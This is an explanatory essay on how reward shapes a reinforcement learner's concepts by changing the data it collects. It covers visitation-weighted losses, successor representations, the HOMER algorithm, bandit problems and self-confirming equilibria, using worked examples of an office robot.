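# How reward shapes what a learner can represent by changing the data it collects

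## How reward reaches a learner's concepts through behaviour

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The learner may be a computer program, but psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe animals and people. A reinforcement learner usually gathers its own data, and that data depends on its actions. By contrast, a program that learns to recognise cats from a fixed set of photographs gets the same photographs however well it does.

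Suppose a robot in an office building gets one point each time it docks at a charger at the end of a corridor, and nothing for anything else. At first it moves mostly at random. After docking a few times it heads for the charger more directly, and soon it only travels up and down that corridor. It never enters the kitchen or the meeting rooms. Its camera has taken thousands of pictures of the corridor and perhaps a dozen of the kitchen doorway, all from the early wandering. The reward has nothing to do with kitchens, but it has changed where the robot goes, so the robot has only those dozen pictures to learn from if it is to learn about kitchens from its own experience.

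The robot's *state* is everything about its current situation that affects what happens next, such as its location, its battery level and whether the door ahead is open. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, and its *policy*, π, is the rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing an action in each state. *On-policy data* is experience generated by the policy currently in training. The *visitation distribution*, d^π(s), measures how often each state s occurs when the learner follows π; the standard definition, as in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), gives later visits less weight.

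A learner seldom has direct access to the state. It receives observations, in this case camera images, and turns them into internal variables, which are its *representation*. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a function φ that converts a sequence of observations into a short list of numbers, from which another function computes the action. A *concept* here means a distinction that the representation makes, such as between an open door and a closed one. Researchers can test for a concept by training a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two cases apart from the network's internal activity. A probe's success is weak evidence on its own, since a network may carry information that it never uses. The evidence is much stronger if altering the activity also makes the robot behave as though the door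 had closed.

### Three links and a return

Reward affects the robot's concepts through the *indirect channel*. Reward changes the policy, the policy changes which states the robot visits, and those states limit what the representation can come to distinguish.

Reinforcement learners commonly discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.95, docking in ten steps is worth about 0.60 of its full reward, and docking in forty steps about 0.13. A detour through the kitchen that delays docking from ten steps to forty therefore removes most of the discounted reward, so training makes the robot's policy less likely to take such detours.

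For the link from policy to data there is a compact formula. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, write the probability of a whole history h of observations o and actions a as a product over its steps:

P_π(h) = ∏ e(o_i | everything before o_i) × π(a_i | everything up to and including o_i)

Here e is the environment, which fixes how likely each observation is. Reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so it can alter the data only by altering π. π contributes a factor at every step, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the policy never turns into the kitchen, no history that includes the inside of the kitchen can occur. Small probabilities have nearly the same effect because they multiply. If a room lies behind four turnings and the robot takes each one time in a hundred, it reaches the room once in a hundred million attempts.

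The robot's representation depends on what the robot has encountered, because training adjusts the network's internal variables to reduce its errors on the data it has. Pictures the robot never took add no errors to reduce. This limits what the robot can learn from its own experience, but its representation may still work for things it has not encountered. A kitchen door looks much like an office door, so the network may generalise correctly from one to the other. A network that started with features learned from millions of photographs may distinguish fridges from filing cabinets on its first day.

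There is also a *return link*, because the robot uses its representation to choose its next action. Suppose φ gives the same numbers for a glass door and the glass wall beside it. The policy chooses actions from those numbers, so it must treat the door and wall alike. The robot then cannot deliberately head for the door, so it gathers little or no data from the room behind it and has little from which to learn the difference. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in maze-navigating learners in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*: actions determine observations, observations update an internal model, and the model guides the next actions. Random movement may still carry the robot through the door, and designers can add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching new or uncertain states. Without some such exploration,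 a gap in the representation can help prevent the robot from collecting the data needed to correct it.

Each of these links can fail. Doubling the points for docking doesn't change the best policy. Two policies can go round a loop of rooms in opposite directions and see much the same things. If engineers froze the robot's image-processing layers before delivery, those layers will turn a given picture into the same numbers wherever the robot drives. Showing that reward shaped a concept by this route therefore requires evidence for every step.

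### Reward in the training signal

Reward can also shape a representation while the data stay the same. Suppose the engineers train the network on the robot's recorded pictures to predict how much reward will follow each one. A carpeted lobby and a tiled passage, both ten steps from the charger, should get the same prediction. The network may do this most easily by representing the two places alike, although they look quite different. In this *direct channel*, reward is part of the training signal, and states followed by the same amount of reward tend to get similar representations.

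Echchahed and Castro classify methods of representation learning partly by whether the task's rewards influence the representation. Reward-based methods use those rewards, while reward-free methods rely on the dynamics of the environment or on visual features. They also separate coupled methods, which train the representation jointly with the policy or with predictions of future reward, from decoupled ones, which train it independently. In a method that is both reward-free and decoupled, reward does not shape the representation directly, but it can still do so through the data the learner collects. For example, a robot's network might learn only to predict the next camera image, with no reward in the calculation, yet the only images it has to learn from are those the robot collected while pursuing reward.

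Goal-defined, or "telic", states take the direct idea to its limit. Amir, Niv and Langdon define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. Two distributions that the learner ranks equally belong to the same telic state, so the goal alone determines which differences count. In their example of "fire", a desire for warmth leads a learner to group things by their capacity to provide it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, and illustrates it with six walking routes to a park. For someone who cares only about arriving, all six routes form one state. If that person also wants a coffee on the way, the routes split into two states, those that pass the café and those that do not.

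The example assumes that the walker knows where the café is. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon say that they assume a fixed model of the environment and set aside how the learner acquired it. But a goal can determine which distinctions would be useful without providing the experience needed to make them. Someone whose habits have never taken them down the café's street cannot sort the routes correctly, however much they want coffee.

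Attention gives a more biological example. Radulescu, Niv and Ballard (2019), in *Holistic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a newcomer to wine who learns that white wines refresh in hot weather, later starts to notice grape varieties, and goes on ignoring the colour of the label. In their account, people learn more readily about the features they attend to, and past rewards adjust what they attend to. They suggest that neurons responding to an attended feature fire more strongly, so an unexpected reward, which releases dopamine, strengthens their connections more than those of neurons responding to unattended features. The example is close to the border between the channels, because a drinker who sees the label but disregards its colour has the same data as before, while one who stops ordering red wine has changed the data.

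### Concepts as tools for getting reward

This section's question about how reward affects concepts goes back to a series of posts that Kaj Sotala published in 2015 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Sotala was worried about AI safety. Designers might teach an AI to stay inside a box, with "inside" understood in terms of classical physics, and the AI might then learn quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a basic notion. To work out what would happen to the instruction, Sotala first asked why a learner has concepts at all.

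In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), Sotala argues that "concepts are cognitive tools that are used for getting rewards". In a small example, an action in state s1 brings a reward, and from each of four other states, s2 to s5, some action leads to s1. A learner should then form a common concept for s2 to s5, and that concept should be closer to the concept of s1 than to that of a state many steps away. Sotala illustrates this with a network that DeepMind trained to play the video game *Space Invaders*. The network's internal representations of game screens were close together when the expected future reward was similar, even where the screens looked different.

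That mostly describes the direct channel, and the illustration cannot show how much the channel through behaviour contributed. The network trained on reward, but it also played the game itself, so its choices determined which screens it saw. Both channels could have helped produce a cluster of similar representations.

*World-models as tools* (2015), Sotala's follow-up post, describes more clearly how a learner's concepts affect its behaviour in turn. A *world model* is the part of a learner that represents the states of its environment and how they lead to one another. Sotala supposed that a learner has several and comes to use whichever has earned it the most reward in a given kind of situation, which need not be the most accurate. A model of another person that takes one second to run and is right 80 per cent of the time may earn more reward than one that takes five seconds and is right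 95 per cent of the time, if the person dislikes waiting. The choice of model then changes the learner's future policy. It also affects whether the learner will ever switch, because the learner uses its current model to judge the alternatives. Sotala saw that a learner could get stuck this way, and suggested a separate mechanism that keeps count of the rewards each model has brought. This count covers only the models the learner has tried, so it would not by itself make up for a lack of experience.

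In a comment under the main post, Sotala conceded that people also seem to have an unsupervised component that builds models of the environment without any reward, such as when children discover that an object's volume is separate from its height. Novelty is rewarding too, so curiosity can produce concepts with no further use. But most people are curious about some subjects and bored by others, which suggested to Sotala that various rewards influence even curiosity.

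One reader argued that much concept formation is just neurons that fire together wiring together. Single neurons may have reward-like processes, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the whole person is pursuing a reward.

Later experiments on mice suggest that exposure without reward can change what a learner represents, at least in vision and hearing. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice learning tasks and of mice that saw the same stimuli without reward. Most of the neural changes appeared in both groups, but only the mice with a task developed a ramping signal that predicted reward. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* reports that mice learned to sort sounds faster when they also heard the sounds without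 feedback.

These results count against a strong reading of Sotala's slogan, on which no concept forms unless it leads to reward. They provide little evidence against the indirect channel, because in both experiments the researchers decided what the mice would see or hear. Outside the laboratory, hunger and thirst strongly influence where an animal goes, and therefore what it can learn from, even if it learns from everything it encounters, rewarded or not.

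### Separating the two channels

In an ordinary training run, changing the reward alters both the training signal and the data, so it is unclear which of them changed the learner's representations. One remedy is to keep the learning objective fixed and vary only behaviour. Shilova and colleagues built artificial learners that share a maze, a network design, a training objective and a reward location, and differ only in how readily they switch from exploring to heading for the reward. Differences between their representations should then come from the data they collected. The separation is good but incomplete, because the shared objective includes a term for predicting reward, and a learner that reaches the reward more often trains that term on more rewarded examples. The behaviour was also set by hand, so the experiment tests how behaviour affects representations through the data, but not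 whether reward would have produced that behaviour.

Researchers can instead keep the data fixed and vary the learner. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same learning rule on identical batches of experience in identical order. Only one network in each pair, the active one, chose the actions that produced the experience. Since both networks received the same states and rewards, neither the coverage of the data nor the reward in them can by itself explain a gap in performance. If the passive network falls behind, it must lack something the active one gets from acting, most likely the chance to act on its own mistakes and learn from the result.

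## How visit frequencies decide which distinctions are learned

A robot that spends its days in one corridor gets most of its practice at telling apart the things in that corridor. Two formulas make this precise. The first is the visitation distribution:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s | π)

The sum is over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and Pr(s_t = s | π) is the probability that a learner following π is in state s at step t. The discount γ^t gives later visits less weight. The factor 1−γ makes d^π(s) sum to one over all states, so d^π(s) is the share of discounted visits that go to s.

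The second formula is the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(θ) = Σ d^π(s) ℓ_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and ℓ_θ(s) for its error at state s, such as the squared difference between a prediction and what happened. The weighting by d^π(s) happens automatically when a learner trains on its own experience, because it averages its errors over the examples it has collected. A state that supplies 30% of the examples gets 30% of the weight in that average. Most programs do not discount their examples, and many draw them from a store of past experience called a replay buffer, so in practice the shares are a blend from several successive policies, but the argument holds for any such shares.

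Training changes θ in the direction that lowers L most steeply, −∇L, where ∇L = Σ d^π(s) ∇ℓ_θ(s). A state with d^π(s) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, so if the robot never visits the kitchen, the network's errors about it don't affect the weights. The weights that process a picture of the kitchen change only as the robot learns about corridors, so whatever the network represents about the kitchen comes from generalisation.

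### Room for only one distinction

Errors on rarely visited states still contribute to the training loss, but how much they affect the representation depends on the network's capacity.

Suppose the building has two rooms on the left and two on the right, and the robot learns to predict whether the light will be on when it enters a room (1 for on, 0 for off). In each pair, one room is always lit and the other never is, and the robot enters both rooms in a pair equally often. The left rooms differ in door colour and the right rooms in carpet pattern. The network can already distinguish left from right, but it has only one spare binary variable, which can record door colour or carpet pattern but not both.

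If the network merges the two left rooms, its best single prediction for them is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whichever room the robot enters. Merging either pair of rooms adds 0.25 times that pair's share of visits to the loss. If the charger is on the left and the robot goes left 90% of the time, merging the left pair adds 0.225 and merging the right pair adds 0.025, so the loss is lower if the network records door colour and ignores the carpets. If the charger is moved to the right and 90% of visits go there, the two amounts swap, and the loss is lower if the network records the carpets instead. The network is trained to predict only the light, so moving the reward changes which distinction it keeps by changing which rooms the robot visits.

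In this example the switch comes when each pair gets exactly half the visits. With 51% of visits on the left, merging the left pair gives a loss of 0.1275 and merging the right pair gives 0.1225, so a perfect optimiser would still use the variable for the doors, although the difference is small enough that real training might settle on either. A rare distinction can still be learned if missing it causes a large enough error. If the two right rooms differed by three units and the left rooms by one, merging the right pair would give a loss of 2.25 times its share of visits, and the two pairs would tie when the right pair got 10% of visits.

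*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) presents a small task in which the learner's capacity is similarly limited. The learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Two states each offer two actions, which makes four values to estimate, but the learner has only three adjustable weights. One weight has to serve the first action in both states, although that action is worth about 100 in the first state and −35 in the second. When the data divide about evenly between these two cases, the shared weight reaches an intermediate value that happens to give the right choice in both states. If the first state's share is below about 48%, or between about 52% and 65%, the learner chooses correctly in only one state.

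Above 65% both are wrong, including the one for which the learner has the most data. Q-learning uses its own estimates of later states as training targets, so an inflated value in the second state raises the estimated value of the action that leads there from the first. The rewards are the same in all these runs, and only the data differ. The researchers fixed the features by hand, so their example is more about the values that a learner with limited features arrives at than about the representation it would build for itself.

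In the same task, when the learner's own policy filled the replay buffer, with random actions only 5% of the time, the estimates swung back and forth. This happened because each change in the policy changed the data, which in turn changed the estimates. Smaller buffers gave larger swings because they held less of the older experience that would have steadied the mix of data.

Visiting one state more often than another can make a network less likely to learn to tell them apart, even when every observation shows which state it is. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment with two states in which each observation is a string of bits. The first bit gives the state and the rest are coin flips. A network has to compress the string to a single bit and then reconstruct it. Keeping the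 state bit is no better than keeping a coin flip when the two states are equally common, and strictly worse when one is more common. With a 90/10 split, a network that drops the state bit can always guess the more common state and be wrong only 10% of the time, whereas its guess at a dropped coin flip is wrong half the time. Which distinctions are learned therefore also depends heavily on the training objective.

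### A representation defined by the policy

In the examples so far, the policy affects the representation because capacity is limited. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, depends on the policy by definition. It describes each state by how often the learner, starting there and following the policy, can expect to visit every state, with later visits discounted.

Let P^π(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step under policy π. It is an average over actions: P^π(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a). Multiplying the matrix P^π by itself t times gives the probabilities of being in each state t steps later. The discounted expected visits are then

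M = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …

where the identity matrix I counts the visit the learner is making now. Multiplying M by γP^π gives the same series without its first term, so M − γP^πM = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP^π)^−1

The definition of M does not include reward. The learner uses reward only afterwards, when it multiplies M by the list of rewards, r, to calculate how much reward to expect from each state, V = Mr. A change in reward therefore changes M only by changing the policy.

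Suppose a learner moves from a start state to a left state with probability p or to a right state with probability 1−p, and then returns to the start. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5. The learner is back at the start every second step, so the start state's expected discounted visits to itself are 1/(1 − γ²) = 1.33. Each visit to the start leads one step later to the left state with probability p, so the start state's entry for left, meaning its expected discounted visits to the left state, is 0.5 × p × 1.33, or 0.67p. At p = 0.9, the start state's entries are 0.60 for left and 0.07 for right. At p = 0.5, they are 0.33 each. The environment is the same in both cases, but a learner that has come to prefer left represents the start state differently.

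Changing p also changes the distances between states. At p = 0.5, the start state's row of M is a Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the rows for both left and right. At p = 0.9, it is 0.97 from left and 1.21 from right, so it is now more similar to the row for the state the learner usually visits next. The distance between the left and right rows is the same at every p because both states lead straight back to the start. Left and right therefore remain distinguishable in an exact successor representation here, however strongly the policy favors one of them.

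Multiplying M by 1−γ makes each row sum to one, as *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) points out for a version that starts counting one step later. The start state's row is then d^π, the visitation distribution, for a learner that begins there. At p = 0.9, its values are 0.67 for the start, 0.30 for left and 0.03 for right.

A learner can find M without knowing P^π. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) explains that standard reinforcement-learning methods can learn M if a count of visits replaces the reward. After a step from s to s′, the learner moves its row for s slightly towards one visit to s plus γ times its current row for s′. In a simple table, only the row for s changes, so the row for a room the robot has never entered keeps its initial value.

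*A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) describes an advantage of keeping M separate from reward. When rewards change, a learner with a fixed policy needs to relearn only the rewards to work out each state's new value. But if the policy should change too, the old M is a poor guide to values under the new policy. If a reward of 1 moves from left to right, the M learned at p = 0.9 gives the start state a value of 0.07, which is correct for the old policy. Once the learner goes right nine times in ten, the correct value is 0.60.

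### Learning the states while learning to reach them

If visits limit what a learner can distinguish, one remedy is to make sure it visits everything. This is hard for a robot exploring a building with a camera, because it never takes exactly the same picture twice and so cannot track where it has been by listing the pictures it has seen. To identify the places it has missed, it needs a representation that groups pictures by place, but to learn that representation it needs pictures from all over the building.

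Misra and colleagues proved that a learner can get out of this circle in what theorists call a *block Markov decision process*. Such an environment has a small number of hidden states, each of which can produce a great many observations, and no observation can come from two different hidden states. Their algorithm, HOMER, depends on a criterion for when two observations may share a representation. They are *kinematically inseparable* if they pass two tests:

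- Backward: each gives the same information about which observation and action came just before it, whatever policy the learner was following.
- Forward: any given action leads from both to the same next observations with the same probabilities.

Two pictures of the same doorway in different light pass both tests. The backward test matters most for exploration. If two observations pass it, a policy that is best for reaching one is also best for reaching the other, so the learner needs only one policy per group.

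A set of such policies is called a *policy cover*. Let η(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can reach state s. A set of policies is an α-policy cover if, for every state s, some policy in the set reaches s with probability at least α × η(s). HOMER guarantees α = 1/2, so if the best policy reaches a storeroom 80% of the time, some policy in the cover must reach it at least 40% of the time.

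HOMER builds the cover one time step at a time. For step h, it starts with policies that together reach every state possible at step h−1. It picks one of these policies at random, follows it to step h−1, takes a random action and records the next observation. About half of its training examples are real transitions recorded this way, and the rest are "imposters", in which the next observation comes from a different episode. HOMER trains a classifier to tell the two apart, with the constraint that each observation must pass through a small number of discrete codes. These codes become the abstract states for step h. For each code, HOMER trains a policy with an internal reward of 1 for reaching it, then adds that policy to the cover. The new policies collect the data for the next step.

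These internal rewards affect the codes only indirectly, by sending the learner to new places, which supply the transitions that the classifier has to sort. The classifier's only targets are "real" and "imposter", so it is never trained to predict reward.

The proof requires the earlier policies to cover every state at the previous step. Without that coverage, the classifier may not learn to distinguish two different states. Suppose the robot enters two offices equally often from the corridor, and one of them can also be entered from a stairwell it has never visited. In the data, the two offices follow the same places and actions at the same rates, so giving them different codes would not reduce the classifier's error.

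Once a learner has merged two states in this way, the merger can persist because it affects which data the learner collects next. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a learner groups observations by predicting which action it has just taken. Two final states follow the same action, so the learner gives them one code. A policy that always reaches the first state collects all the internal reward for that code and never visits the second, so the policy cover has no policy that reaches the second state.

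HOMER's guarantee holds with high probability, and the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the number of abstract states, the number of actions, the length of an episode and the accuracy required. That number does not depend on how many observations are possible. The bound rises steeply when a state is hard to reach, because it contains the cube of 1/η_min, where η_min is the best achievable probability of reaching the hardest state. Halving that probability multiplies the affected terms by eight. The theorem also assumes that the learner's networks can express the right classifier and policies, and that the number of codes is set high enough in advance. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes the need to set the number of codes in advance, and calls it impractical to learn a policy for reaching every abstract state.

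Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on a simulated combination lock 100 steps long, with ten possible actions at each step. At every step the learner is in one of two good states, each with a single right action, or in a dead state it cannot leave. A wrong action leads to the dead state but gives a reward of 0.1 half of the time. The full reward of 1 requires 100 right actions in a row, which random play would produce once in 10^100 attempts.

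Two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, failed on locks of more than three steps and learned to collect the small rewards instead. With a bonus for novelty, they solved locks of 25 steps but failed at 50. HOMER solved every length tested, up to 100 steps. PCID, an earlier algorithm that also has a guarantee, failed at every length because it could not separate the two good states and so had to take the same action in both. HOMER correctly merged these states at step 8 of one lock, where the same action happened to be right in both. The lock is an extreme case that the researchers designed to defeat ordinary exploration, so the size of HOMER's lead is weak evidence about environments that are easier to explore.

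Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, later simplified HOMER and dropped the assumption that every state is reasonably easy to reach. Their guarantee requires the policy cover to reach each hidden state with a probability within ε of the best possible, so the cover may entirely miss any state that no policy reaches with probability greater than ε.

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows that, under a plausible cryptographic assumption, exploring such an environment can take much more computing time than learning to predict in it from data that someone else supplies. In some environments, the gap exceeds any chosen power of the problem's size. One difference the paper points to is that an explorer has to keep changing its policy, or it would probably never see most of the states.

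### When the skew matters less

The four-room example depended on the network having only one binary variable. With a second, the network can record both door colour and carpet pattern, so the loss falls to zero whether the robot goes left 90% of the time or 99%. More generally, if some setting of the weights makes the error zero at every state, that setting is optimal for any nonzero visit shares.

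Frequency then mainly affects how fast the learner learns each distinction. If the distinctions on the left and right depend on separate weights and the robot goes left 90% of the time, the gradient for the right is initially a ninth as large as the gradient for the left, and simple gradient descent takes about nine times as many steps to reduce the error on the right by the same proportion. A learner that stops training early, or stops going right, may never fully learn the distinctions on the right.

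Santos and colleagues also tested networks large enough to represent the correct values, training them on fixed datasets from six environments where actions had almost entirely predictable results. When they added data so that every combination of state and action appeared at least once, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm did substantially better in all six environments. A more cautious algorithm, which lowers its value estimates for actions that are scarce in the data, gained little.

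Yet performance could still fall as the data moved further from what an optimal policy would have produced, even when every combination was present. The researchers attribute this to estimated values not spreading properly from state to state during training. They measured rewards and did not look inside the networks, so the result shows that visit frequencies can affect learning even with ample capacity, but not that the frequencies changed the networks' concepts.

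The *Laplacian representation* provides more direct evidence about representations. It gives each state a short list of coordinates and places states close together if one often follows the other. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which training minimises the squared distance between successive states, averaged over the transitions that the learner's policy produces. A further term keeps the coordinates from all collapsing to the same value. The calculation does not use reward, but the average again weights each state by how often the learner visits it.

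Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much skew in the data such a representation can tolerate. They rescaled the coordinates so that the distance between two states reflects how many steps a random walk needs to get from one to the other and back. They trained networks on data from a maze with 391 states, using a setting τ to control where episodes began. At τ = 0 all starting positions were equally likely, and higher values put more of the starts in dead-end rooms. Up to τ = 3.0, the learned distances still tracked how hard it was to get from place to place, and a second learner guided towards a goal by these distances performed only slightly worse. At τ = 10 the method failed because so much of the maze was missing from the data that the recorded transitions no longer joined up into a single map.

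This is good evidence that a moderate skew need not distort a representation, at least in a small maze. But the test was fairly mild. Only the starting positions changed, and the policy still chose its moves at random, so the learner tried every direction wherever it went. A reward-seeking policy would skew the moves as well as the starting points. The network also received the robot's coordinates as input, which probably made it easier to represent areas the robot rarely visited.

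Giorgi and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the failure occurred when the map split into separate parts. Their upper limit on the error in estimating future reward from these coordinates contains the factor 1/√λ₂, which grows as λ₂ falls. λ₂ measures how well connected the states are under the learner's policy, and it is zero if they split into separate groups. In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid, adding up to 50 walls lowered λ₂ and raised the error. A policy that rarely goes through a doorway should have much the same effect as a wall across it, although the simulations varied only the walls. The limit is an average weighted by visits, so even when it is low, the representation may be poor in places the learner seldom goes.

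All these tests used data from a fixed policy. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an Atari-playing agent whose policy and representation change together. The agent's choices determine its experience, which refines a Laplacian representation. The agent then uses that representation to learn new multi-step behaviours, and these alter its later choices. Wayfarer's designers had to adjust the training method in two places because the data kept changing as the agent learned.

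## When reward-seeking leaves an error uncorrected

A learner that goes where it expects the most reward tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. For example, a robot that wrongly expects to find a charger in the meeting room will drive there, find none and lower its estimate. But if there is a charger and the robot doesn't expect one, it will stay away and collect no data that could correct its mistake.

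### Giving up on the better option

Suppose the robot can use a known charger, which works exactly half the time, or an unknown one, which in fact works 60% of the time. Each successful charge is worth one point. The robot starts with a uniform prior for the unknown charger, meaning that it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the rate is

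(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The robot always takes the charger with the higher estimate and breaks ties toward the unknown one. The unknown charger's estimate is at least 1/2 exactly when s is at least f, so the robot stops using it as soon as failures exceed successes. It never tries that charger again, because using the known charger gives it no information about the unknown one.

Let q be the probability that a robot with equal numbers of successes and failures eventually quits. The next trial fails with probability 0.4, and the robot quits at once. If the trial succeeds, the robot is one success ahead. To quit from there it has to fall back to level and then fall one further, and each of these drops has probability q. So

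q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The smaller one is correct because the chance of quitting within n trials is zero when n = 0, and if it is at most 2/3 for n trials, then by the equation it is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 2/3 for n + 1 trials.

Two-thirds of the robots therefore abandon the better charger for good. Most of these quit early. 40% of all robots quit after a single failure, with an estimate of 1/3, and 54% have quit by the fifth trial. The remaining third never quit, and their estimates end up close to 0.6. The long-run estimate averaged over all the robots is about 0.45, although every trial was a fair sample of the charger's true rate. The average is biased because robots stop testing the charger after bad luck and continue after good luck.

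If the true rate is 40%, the equation becomes q = 0.6 + 0.4q², whose solutions are 1 and 1.5. Since q is a probability, it must be 1, so the robot always quits, which is the right choice. Quitting takes five trials on average, and each trial earns an average of 0.1 points less than the known charger would, so the robot loses about half a point in total by overestimating the charger. If it wrongly quits the 60% charger, it loses an average of 0.1 points on every later visit, or 100 points over a thousand visits.

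### Learners that plan ahead

The robot in this example ignores the value of information. A more far-sighted robot would accept a few failures to find a good charger, because it could use that charger for a long time. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite set of prices. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy, which balances today's income against what a price might reveal, may never learn the truth about demand.

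A calculation with the two chargers shows why. Suppose the robot plans optimally with a discount factor of 0.99, and its first four trials of the unknown charger all fail. It now estimates that this charger works 1/6 of the time, so it expects a fifth trial to earn 0.33 points less than the other charger would. It also sees only a 1 in 32 chance that the unknown charger works more than half the time. Even if the fifth trial revealed the exact rate, the expected gain over the discounted future would be only 0.26 points, so quitting is the right decision given what the robot knows. If the charger's true rate is 60%, four failures in a row happen with probability 0.4⁴, so at least 2.6% of optimal planners give up the better charger, which is far fewer than two in three.

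In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) showed in a more general setting that discounting leads to incomplete learning. The optimal strategy in their model always takes the option with the highest Gittins index, a score that reflects both the reward the option is likely to bring and the value of learning more about it. An option whose score falls below the rest yields no further data, so its score doesn't change.

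A learner may have to give up very little reward to avoid leaving an error uncorrected. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that there is always a policy within any chosen margin of the optimum that lets the learner discover everything its data could in principle reveal. For example, the learner can postpone its experiments until discounting makes the lost reward negligible. But they also showed that other policies within the same margin lead to very different learning outcomes, so near-optimal reward is a poor guide to how much a learner knows.

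### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept Levine and Fudenberg (1993) introduced in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise, but because those situations never arise, players see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, however often they repeat the game.

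Suppose the robot predicts that a cleaner will switch it off if it enters the kitchen, but the cleaner would actually step aside. Given its prediction, the robot does best to stay out. It may predict the cleaner's behaviour in the corridor perfectly, in which case testing its predictions against its own experience would reveal no errors.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that, under certain further conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, which would limit the damage from untested beliefs. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved this claim with a counterexample.

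### From wrong values to missing concepts

So far the robot has misjudged how good an option is. Avoiding an option can also keep the robot from discovering that it treats two different kinds of thing as one.

Suppose half the rooms behind glass doors contain a charger, which earns the robot 1 point, and the other half have a wet floor, which loses it 2 points. Doors to rooms with chargers have blue signs, and doors to rooms with wet floors have red ones. Driving past a door earns nothing. If the robot's representation records only whether a door is glass or wooden, its best estimate for entering a glass door is −0.5, so it learns to avoid them. That estimate is correct on average, but the robot misses an average of half a point per glass door that it could have earned by entering only those with blue signs.

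While the robot is still entering glass doors, its training pushes it to learn the missing distinction. A prediction of −0.5 is wrong by 1.5 points every time, a squared error of 2.25, and recording the colour of the sign would remove all of that error. Once the robot stops going in, its new data no longer includes these errors. It may well stop before it has any chance to learn the distinction, because a quarter of the time the first two glass doors it tries both have red signs, and colour then explains nothing in its data.

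How much the robot loses depends on what else it learns from. It still sees the signs as it drives past, so if it is also learning to predict its camera images, it may represent their colour well. But it cannot learn from driving past that the colour predicts what is in the room. If the two kinds of room differ only in something visible from inside, the robot has no data on the difference.

The robot does approach wooden doors, so if some of them lead to wet floors, it will find out by driving in, and each bad outcome gives it a reason to divide the category. A reward-seeking learner should therefore tend to make finer distinctions among the things it approaches than among those it avoids. Psychologists have shown in human volunteers that avoidance can leave an error uncorrected, though avoidance alone doesn't show that a person lacks a concept.

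### What breaks the trap

The most direct remedy is forced exploration. If the robot chooses a charger at random on 5% of its trips, 2.5% of all trips go to the one it has abandoned. It needs one more success than failure there to even out that charger's record. If the true success rate is 60%, this takes five tries on average, or about 200 trips. The robot may then abandon the charger again, but the random tries continue, so its estimate eventually approaches 0.6. The drawback is a small permanent loss if the abandoned charger really is worse. Occasional random choices are much less likely to lead the robot to a room that lies behind several turnings, which is one reason designers also use exploration bonuses.

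Noise can have the same effect by accident. For example, a slipping wheel may carry the robot through a glass door. Circumstances may also change. If the known charger deteriorates until it works only 30% of the time, a robot that estimates that the other charger works 1/3 of the time will go back to the other one.

In *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi analyse a learner that receives a random clue about the rewards before each choice. If the clues vary enough, each option will sometimes look like the better one, so the learner gathers data on both by following the clues. They prove that when the clues vary too little, no policy can beat a certain limit on performance.

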